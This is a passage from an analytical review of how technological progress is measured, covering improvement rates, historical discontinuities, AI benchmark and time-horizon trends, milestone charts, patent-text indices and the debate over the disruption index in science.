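Basnet and Magee propose a model to explain why the rates differ so much. In it, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined in turn, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially in every field. The more strongly the parts of a product interact, the less of that growth turns into better performance. A change to one part of an engine affects heat, weight and vibration elsewhere, and engineers have to deal with all of these effects. Chips mostly move information rather than power, so designers can improve one part and leave the rest alone. Scaling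 also matters, since shrinking improves a transistor but generally not an aeroplane. The model fits the known pattern, but Basnet and Magee wanted further tests of its predictions.

### Whether the rates have risen

Nagy and colleagues tested whether the rate of improvement in information technology has risen over time. They used six data series, which cover data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each with and without accounting for cost. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century, so the computing data begin with mechanical calculators and the storage data with punched cards.

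They fitted a family of curves, y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), where α sets the level, β the speed and λ the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the curve is hyperbolic and its doubling time falls by the same amount every year. If λ is −0.1, for example, a doubling time of three years shrinks by about 25 days a year and reaches zero after 43 years. In all six series, λ was statistically significantly below zero, so a constant growth rate did not fit.

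This is good evidence that information technology sped up over more than a century, but much weaker evidence about how it sped up. Nagy and colleagues also tried a line with a single kink, meaning one constant rate followed by a faster one. After a penalty for its extra parameters, this line scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, though by margins too small to establish which is right. The two curves look alike over the years with data but give very different forecasts. A hyperbola implies ever faster progress until the trend breaks down, while a single kink gives no indication of whether there will be another.

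Later work on many technologies favours constant rates of improvement. Singh and colleagues rely on a 2016 study by Farmer and Lafond, who found that performance follows a random walk around an exponential. In a random walk, each year's gain is the average plus or minus some luck, which later years do not cancel out. Performance can therefore drift away from its exponential trend for decades even if the underlying rate never changes. The 2011 test assumed instead that deviations fade with time, which makes a long lucky stretch easier to mistake for acceleration. Luck is unlikely to explain all six series, but it could explain some of the bend.

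Improvement in individual components has clearly slowed. Cegłowski noted that processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* reports a slowdown in DRAM, a computer's working memory. For about 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years, or 59% a year. From 1998 they doubled it every two years, or 41% a year, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once, or 19% a year. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when Rieber wrote, because designers had found other ways to use the additional transistors. Floods in Thailand in October 2011 interrupted the fall in hard-disk prices, which no one could have predicted from the price curve.

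Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that a technology's cost falls with time. Wright's law predicts that it falls with experience, by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows exponentially, the two laws predict the same costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both on historical data and found that they performed almost equally well, with errors that grew at a regular rate the further ahead one forecast. A forecaster can use either while production keeps growing at its usual pace. Once production levels off, Wright's law predicts a slowdown and Moore's does not, so the past success of a trend doesn't show whether it would continue if investment dropped.

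Acceleration is not unique to computing. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports faster-than-exponential growth in small arms, from bows to modern rifles, over about 800 years. The trend appears in a combined measure of merit, but not in projectile energy alone. The researchers derived the measure's formula from the same historical data and chose it partly for its regularity, so the trend was likely to look regular. The result is interesting but needs a test on weapons that were not used to choose the formula.

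### Sudden jumps

Progress might arrive in leaps even where the long-run rate is steady. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers airspeed and 37 other trends. The researchers found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Many were in trends with data so noisy or sparse that a jump meant little. Ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years of progress that also departed clearly from the earlier trend.

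| Year | Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1858 | *SS Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
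| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

At least one such jump occurs in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. That overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked mainly at technologies where they or others suspected one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers a broader set of 50 technologies, finds big jumps in 12, and gives a rough estimate that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Its author thinks even 8% may be too high.

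Several of the jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold on some other measure before it could set a record. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright Flyer could already fly at about 30 mph, as fast as the best ocean liners averaged in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend in ships. But planes could not fly the 1,600 miles nonstop until 1919, so 16 years of gains in speed entered the transatlantic record at once. Missiles are an even clearer case, since an unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to reach the other side. Someone could have predicted that jump from rocket speeds, though not from the transatlantic record.

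Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to what people wanted from it. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss and never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

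Changes in the rate of improvement may be more important than the jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For instance, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year after the discovery of a new family of ceramics. Grace describes the link between jumps and rate changes as a quick observation that somebody should check.

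The survey offers little evidence that jumps are becoming more frequent. Seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900 happened by 1960, counting smaller ones equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a jump. Computer chess ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, was also only a few years ahead, though the two earlier years of results were barely enough to establish a trend.

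### Finding a rate for AI

AI has no natural equivalent of miles per hour. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and report the percentage a model gets right. These scores don't suit a logarithmic plot because they can't exceed 100%, so they follow an S-curve whatever happens to the underlying ability. When scores are near the top, the benchmark is saturated, meaning better models can hardly score higher and the remaining errors may come from faulty questions.

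The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model uses the results to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Because the same AI models are tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, and new ones can replace old ones as those saturate.

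METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it then fits a curve for each AI model, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Unlike a test score, the time horizon has no upper limit, provided that METR keeps finding longer tasks.

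| Model | Date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

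The Claude models come from the company Anthropic and the others from OpenAI. The date for Mythos Preview is that of METR's evaluation.

Rates of improvement on the ECI are meaningful in points per year but not in percentages, because the index's zero is arbitrary. It makes no sense, for example, to say that AI improved by 33% between GPT-4 and Astra. Equal gains in points multiply the odds of passing a test of given difficulty by roughly the same factor, so a straight line on the ECI is comparable to exponential growth in other technologies. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

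METR's original 2025 paper put the doubling time of the horizon at about seven months (207 days). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a new set of tasks, put it at about three months (89 days) for models since 2024. Later estimates are longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about four months.

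A four-month doubling time is a slope of 2.1 a year. If the MIT estimates are slopes, only two of the 1,757 technologies improve faster, both in software. But the comparison is loose, because doubling task length isn't necessarily equivalent to doubling the performance of a chip or a battery.

### How well the acceleration holds up

As with airspeed, the size of the acceleration depends heavily on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. On a linear scale, the horizon grew by about 29 minutes a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 350 minutes a year from there to Opus 4.5, twelve times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, progress was only about one and a half times as fast in the second period, because the doubling time fell from a little under six months to a little under four.

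The doubling time also depends on the start date. In METR's January 2026 figures, it is about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Either steady acceleration or a single speed-up around 2024 would produce this pattern. *METR Time Horizons* argues for a single speed-up. It predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, takes up a large share of companies' computing power and that share can no longer grow quickly.

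Among publicly released models, progress on the ECI also seems to have sped up once and then stayed at roughly the new rate, rather than continuing to accelerate. A later Epoch page, with data to September 2026, puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the score rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

A large part of the apparent speed-up in the horizon trend in early 2026 came from METR revising its estimates for existing models when it moved to a new set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Even with the smaller GPT-4 fall, the ratio between GPT-5's horizon and GPT-4's grew 2.4-fold, which adds one and a quarter doublings although neither model changed. That shortens the average doubling time between them from a little over six months to a little under five. The new tasks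 are probably better, and METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old estimate's margin of error.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes progress look faster than it was in any trend that starts in 2023 or 2024. This doesn't explain growth since early 2025, because the best models were already past that range.

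Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. METR can locate the 50% point reliably only if its set contains enough tasks that the model fails. If the set had ten tasks longer than a working day, one more success would move the score on them by ten percentage points. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set it used for Mythos Preview. As that set saturated, the choice of statistical method mattered more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Applying that cut to Opus 4.5 alone lengthens the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a little under four months to a little over four.

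The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error if it gave the harder tasks to more capable people, who finish faster, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

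The strongest recent claim of acceleration comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up on Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

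This would be a second acceleration, on top of the one in 2024, and it is hard to see in public data. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that released models alone fit a single step up at Mythos followed by the old rate, and that the case for a second acceleration depends on adding unreleased ones. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, counts three of these, and three points at the end of a line have a lot of influence on its slope. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The finding still deserves weight because the interval excludes a constant rate and METR saw more than is public, but outsiders can't yet check it.

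### What a higher score leaves out

A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a person two working days, so it can't take over such work without someone checking the results. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and the model succeeds half the time at negligible cost. If checking the result takes one hour, trying the model first takes an average of six hours of the person's time (one for the check, plus a 50% chance of spending ten on the task), which saves four. If checking takes five hours, trying the model first saves nothing. The same horizon can therefore be very valuable in programming, where tests often catch errors in seconds, and worth little in work that takes an expert half a day to judge.

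Benchmarks favour the work at which AI improves fastest. Both benchmarks and reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, need answers that a computer can mark. METR has begun to test other kinds of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new round of evaluations, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that the models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

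Data from actual work support the same conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

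Naam is right that a benchmark horizon overstates what a model can do in an ordinary job, and METR's own results on judgment support him. His evidence about the growth rate is weaker, because it covers four months at one company and employees choose which tasks to give the model. If they give a better model messier work, its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even as it becomes more useful to them.

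## Counts of inventions, patents and papers

Rates of improvement describe existing technologies. To measure how fast people invent new ones, researchers count milestones, patents or scientific papers. Some conclude that the pace of invention will soon approach infinity, others that it has been declining since 1873. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count and what they divide the count by.

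### Milestone charts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for acceleration. According to his "law of accelerating returns" (1999), people use each generation of technology to build the next, so the pace of change grows exponentially. When one technology nears its limits, another takes over. In a 2001 essay he wrote that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. The figure follows if the pace doubles every decade and each decade is counted at the pace reached by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the last 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

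Kurzweil supported the law with a chart of milestones from the distant past to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. Farming, for example, began roughly 10,000 years ago and writing came about 5,000 years later, so farming appears at 10,000 across and 5,000 up. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gap after each event is roughly proportional to how long ago the event happened.

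If each gap between events is half the age of the earlier event, an event 8,000 years ago is followed by others 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and infinitely many fit in before the present. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity on the date from which the chart measures age. That is a little suspicious, because anyone in 1900 whose list thinned out with age in the same way would have found the events converging on 1900.

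The physicist Theodore Modis drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he used thirteen sets of milestones from scientific sources, covering the time since the Big Bang. He assumed all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the increase in complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Halving the time between milestones therefore doubles the increase in complexity, so he could draw a curve of complexity from dates alone. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic, which implied that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that the same points can fit either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

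### Recency bias

Both interpretations assume that the gaps on the list reflect gaps in history, but they may reflect what people remember. Suppose people make one important invention every year, with no acceleration, and a historian lists an invention from *a* years ago with probability 2/*a*.

| Age of invention | Chance that the list includes it | Real gap | Average gap on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
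| 10 years | 20% | 1 year | 5 years |
| 100 years | 2% | 1 year | 50 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.2% | 1 year | 500 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.02% | 1 year | 5,000 years |

More generally, suppose inventions arrive at a constant rate *r* and an invention of age *a* has a *c*/*a* chance of being listed. The list then has *rc*/*a* events per year around age *a*, so the average gap is *a*/(*rc*). Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(*a*) − log(*rc*), a straight line with a slope of one. This is the line on the milestone chart, produced here entirely by forgetting.

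Merging old events has the same effect. A list may count the domestication of wheat, rice, goats and cattle, which happened in different places over thousands of years, as the single entry "farming", but have separate entries for the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Schmidhuber, whose halving intervals follow the same pattern, himself wondered whether the pattern was a by-product of how people allot memory to past events.

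To answer the charge that he had chosen convenient events, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists by different compilers in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The lists' agreement is good evidence that he did not pick the dates to suit his argument. It does little to rule out recency bias, because the compilers all looked back from roughly the same time, and averaging their lists doesn't remove a bias they share.

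A defender's better reply is that nobody forgets farming or writing. But this works only if the recent entries are equally important, and it's hard to see how anyone could show that the personal computer matters as much as farming.

The best reply is that a constant rate of invention is implausible. A few million people were alive 10,000 years ago, compared with about eight billion now, so even if inventiveness per person had never changed, the number of inventions per year would have risen more than a thousandfold. Some acceleration is therefore very likely. But we can't tell from the chart how much, because any mix of real acceleration and forgetting produces the same line if it makes listed inventions rarer in proportion to their age. Roser's timeline has the same problem.

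Comparing lists compiled at different times could distinguish the two explanations. If forgetting causes the pattern, the decades just before 1900 should have many entries on a list from 1900 but few on a modern list. If the acceleration is real, those decades should have about as many entries on both.

Another possible test is to forecast the next milestone. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* about twenty years later, Modis reported that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as the latest of 14 milestones since the control of fire, judged it as important as the internet, and expected the next milestone in 2050–2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*,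 Modis (2026) still expects novelty to slow soon.

If AI was already a milestone by 2025, it came at least eight years before the logistic curve's date. Someone who prefers the exponential curve could also nominate AlexNet in 2012, or smartphones. The forecasts are a weak test if the forecaster decides afterwards what counts as a milestone.

### Inventions per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, counted many more events and found a decline in the yearly number per person. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) takes 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divides the number per year by the world's population. The fitted curve peaks in 1873. The table evaluates Huebner's formula for several years, using standard population estimates.

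| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 1975 | 4.1 | 10 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

The number of events per year nearly doubled in the century after 1873, while the number per person fell by more than a third. Huebner himself notes that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew faster than innovation did. The total is more relevant to how quickly the world changes, while the number per person is closer to a measure of how hard inventing has become.

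World population is also a bad denominator, since much of its growth came in poor countries where few people had the chance to do research. Huebner recognised this and repeated the exercise with US patents per US resident, which peaked in 1916. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. Huebner noted the upswing but still thought a bell curve fitted best. But the recovery continued, and in 2019 the US Patent Office granted US residents about 167,000 patents, or roughly 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the old peak.

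Huebner also estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. This limit comes from the choice of a bell curve, which always produces a maximum total because the area under it is finite. The curve also implies that the number of important events would fall from 36 a year in 2000 to about 23 in 2024, which seems unlikely for a period that produced large language models.

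Others accepted some of his evidence but interpreted it differently. A review summarised in the discussion thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) suggests human-initiated innovation may level off as technology satisfies more of people's needs. According to the blog post *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), Modis agreed that exponential growth couldn't last but expected a long, slow decline that mirrored the rise.

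The events also vary greatly in importance. The history Huebner used has 37 entries for Space Shuttle missions. He argued that removing such minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper, and he is probably right about the Shuttle. But the height of the curve also depends on how many entries the historians gave each development.

### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Counting patents doesn't require a historian to judge which inventions matter, but it gives a new fastener the same weight as the transistor. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy used the wording of US patents since 1840 to separate major inventions from minor ones. They looked for patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones.

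Their program represents each patent by the words in it and gives more weight to words that were rare in earlier patents. If it measured rarity over the whole period instead, a word that a breakthrough had made common would get little weight, even in the patent that introduced it. The program then scores pairs of patents by how much weighted vocabulary they share. A patent's importance is its similarity to patents from the following years (ten, in their main index) divided by its similarity to patents from the previous five.

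Suppose an ordinary patent has an average similarity of 0.3 to both earlier and later patents. Its ratio of later to earlier similarity is 1. An unusual patent that resembles little before or after it might score 0.1 on both, which also gives a ratio of 1. A patent that scores 0.1 against earlier patents and 0.3 against later ones has a ratio of 3, because other inventors have taken up its vocabulary.

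Kelly and his co-authors call the top tenth of patents breakthroughs. The number of breakthroughs per head of the US population peaks in three periods: around 1870–80, from 1920 to 1935, and from the mid-1980s to the end of the data. Many were in electricity and transport in the late nineteenth century, chemicals and electrical goods between the wars, and computing and communications since the 1980s. The first peak agrees well with Huebner's, but the most recent contradicts his claim of steady decline. The long lulls between peaks don't fit steady acceleration either.

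The recent peak calls for some caution because changes in the law and in companies' habits greatly increased the number of US patents after the early 1980s, and more patents give more chances of reaching the top tenth. The researchers also subtract each year's average score, because vocabulary and the quality of scanned text change over time. The index therefore counts patents that stand out from others of their year, but doesn't show whether the average patent has become more or less original.

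### The disruption index

In a 2023 paper in Nature, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure whether new work, on average, replaces older work or builds on it. If a paper makes the work it cites obsolete, later authors should cite the paper and stop citing that older work, but if it extends the older work, they should cite both.

The index, known as the CD index, uses every later paper, usually within five years, that cites the original paper or anything in its reference list. Let F be the number that cite only the original paper, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. Then:

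CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1, where every later paper cites both the original and its references, to 1, where every later paper cites only the original. If five of ten later papers cite only the original, two cite both and three cite only its references, the score is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3.

Famous papers can have high or low scores. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave physicists and chemists a practical way to calculate the behaviour of electrons, scores −0.22. Both received more than a hundred citations within five years.

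Park and his co-authors calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Average scores fell in every field, mostly in the earlier years. The table shows the largest and smallest declines.

| Field | Average at start | Average in 2010 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 92% |
| Physical science papers | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Computer and communications patents | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 79% |
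| Drug and medical patents | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 92% |

The finding reached US congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist.

### Missing reference lists

A weakness of the index is that any cited paper without recorded references gets the maximum score. If the database had lost the original paper's reference list in the example, the two papers that cited both it and its references would appear to cite only the original, and the three that cited only its references would drop out of the calculation. F would then be 7, and B and R would both be zero, so the score would jump from 0.3 to 1.

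Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this produced most of the decline. The 2023 paper's averages included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, but a bug in plotting software left them out of its histograms. The papers came from Web of Science, a commercial database whose reference lists Holst and colleagues could not look up, so they used an open database, SciSciNet, instead. There, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Of the patents with a score of 1, 78% had none.

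They then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did cite earlier work. Entries with no recorded references become rarer over time, which lowers the average score even if science hasn't changed. Without these entries, the decline in the average score disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

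The 4.3% of Web of Science papers with a score of 1 contribute 0.043 to the average score. The average is only 0.040, so all the other papers must average about zero.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics chose a bad database, SciSciNet. It has about three times as many works without references as the data Park, Leahey and Funk used. A fifth of the works they could match were not research, including 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and similar items. Keyword searches also turned up 456 *For Dummies* guides and two dozen Curious George picture books, which cite nothing. The proportion of such items fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, so SciSciNet would show a drop in works without references even if no reference lists were missing.

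They also looked up the critics' sample of 100 papers in Web of Science. Of the 48 they found, 45 had proper reference lists there, and their 2023 study had excluded the other three. This is probably their best point, since it suggests that the errors in SciSciNet were much rarer in the data behind the original result. It doesn't settle the dispute over patents, for which both sides used the same source.

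### How large is the remaining decline?

Both teams ran much the same regression, which estimates the change in the index while controlling separately for papers without references. Park and colleagues find that the index still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Holst and colleagues say that the decline in papers disappears. The teams disagree partly about what counts as a large change.

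On a scale from −1 to 1, a fall of 0.082 is small. Park and colleagues compare it with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and one by a Nobel laureate (0.131), and note that a change of that size would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that scores bunch tightly around zero, because R is usually much larger than F and B. Even a small change therefore moves a paper past many others. The comparison with Nobel laureates is more informative than the percentile, though a gap of 0.09 may also mean that the index isn't very good at identifying great work.

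The teams also disagree about a shuffling test, in which a program randomly rearranges who cites whom but keeps each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found almost the same decline in the shuffled networks as in the real ones, and concluded that the decline can't reflect what scientists chose to cite. Park and colleagues answer that shuffling preserves R, so they would expect similar trends. When they leave R out of the formula, the decline persists in the real network, while the shuffled one stays flat.

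Nature published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their claim, at least in the title, from calling the errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline in 2024 to saying that they "can partially drive" it. In a statement, the critics' university, VUB (2026), still says that almost the entire decline disappears, but adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, calls the remaining decline large.

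Missing data probably inflated the early scores and so exaggerated the original declines of 79% to 100%. Some decline seems to remain after the correction, more convincingly in patents than in papers. But *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) points to another bias in the patent data, caused by leaving out patents from before a given date. If a database starts in the 1970s, a patent from 1980 loses its links to most of the older patents it cites, while one from 2010 loses few.

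### Longer reference lists

A score from 1945 would not be comparable with one from 2010 even with perfect records, because reference lists have become much longer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Across science, lists grow by about 1.8% a year. As lists grow, a paper's references collect more citations from papers that don't cite the paper itself, which raises R and moves the score towards zero.

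As a rough estimate, growth of 1.8% a year makes reference lists about 3.2 times as long between 1945 and 2010. If R grows in proportion in the earlier example, it rises from 3 to almost 10 and the score falls from 0.3 to about 0.18, a 40% decline with no change in how later authors treat the paper itself. Where R is already very large, the decline approaches its maximum of 69%. Longer lists could therefore explain a large part of the reported decline, though the growth in R alone could not explain all of it. Longer lists can also affect B, since an author who cites 50 papers instead of 7 is more likely to cite one of the original paper's references.

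Petersen and colleagues controlled for these changes in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. They found a slight rise in disruptiveness from 2005 to 2015, but described the trend as no larger than noise. Their study provides little evidence about the steepest part of the reported decline, which came before 1995.

### A hundred studies with similar results

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), by Wu, Wu and colleagues including Park, Leahey and Funk, lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, and a large majority report a decline. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because most of the studies apply some version of the same index to a few overlapping databases and would share the index's faults. The studies also came mainly from a search for work citing four papers in this literature, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss relevant research.

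Studies that avoid citations are more valuable. One uses the text of US patents and finds that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others compare the features of cars and mobile phones, or the sound of Brazilian forró music, and also find declines. But some of these studies may have a similar problem at the edges of their data. The car study finds that earlier models are more disruptive, but its data start in 2014, so models from that year may look original only because the data include no predecessors.

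Fetal surgery is an exception, as is AI research after 2014. Disruption rose in both, though a study of AI patents from 1976 to 2020 found a decline. Young fields may well be more disruptive than mature ones. If so, the average across all of science would fall as fields age, even if each new field were as disruptive as earlier fields were when young.

The meaning of a high score is also uncertain. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, conclude that the index measures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. By this account, a paper that opens up a new question might score lower than one that slightly improves the answer to an old one.

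Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, go further and argue that the index measures only citing habits. A paper scores 0.33 if only three later papers are counted, two that cite it alone and one that also cites its references. They also ranked countries by the share of papers with positive scores, using data from a recent study of ageing scientists. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. They suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded research systems may cite differently, perhaps replacing international references with local ones. Their ranking is a good reason not to use the index to compare countries. It is weaker evidence against a trend within one field, where citing habits differ less, although those habits have also changed over time.

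### Comparing counts across time

The text measure of Kelly and his co-authors shows a surge of breakthrough patents after 1985, while the disruption index shows the average US patent becoming less disruptive over much of the same period. Both can be right, because Kelly's group counts breakthrough patents per person and Park's team averages over all patents. If breakthroughs increase but routine patents increase faster, the average falls.

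The same applies to papers. One study in Wu and colleagues' list finds that the share of papers with positive disruption scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. The figures in Petersen and colleagues' paper imply that the number of papers published each year grows by about 3.3% annually, which would multiply it by six over those 55 years. Even with the share down to two-fifths of its earlier level, the number of papers with positive scores would then be about two and a half times as high. So even if every score is correct, disruptive science has declined, stayed constant or grown since 1965, depending on the measure.

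The number of highly disruptive papers is the most relevant of these measures to the pace of change, because routine papers do not undo breakthroughs. A constant number each year means a constant absolute pace. But this assumes that a highly disruptive paper from 2020 contributes as much as one from 1965, which citation data cannot establish.

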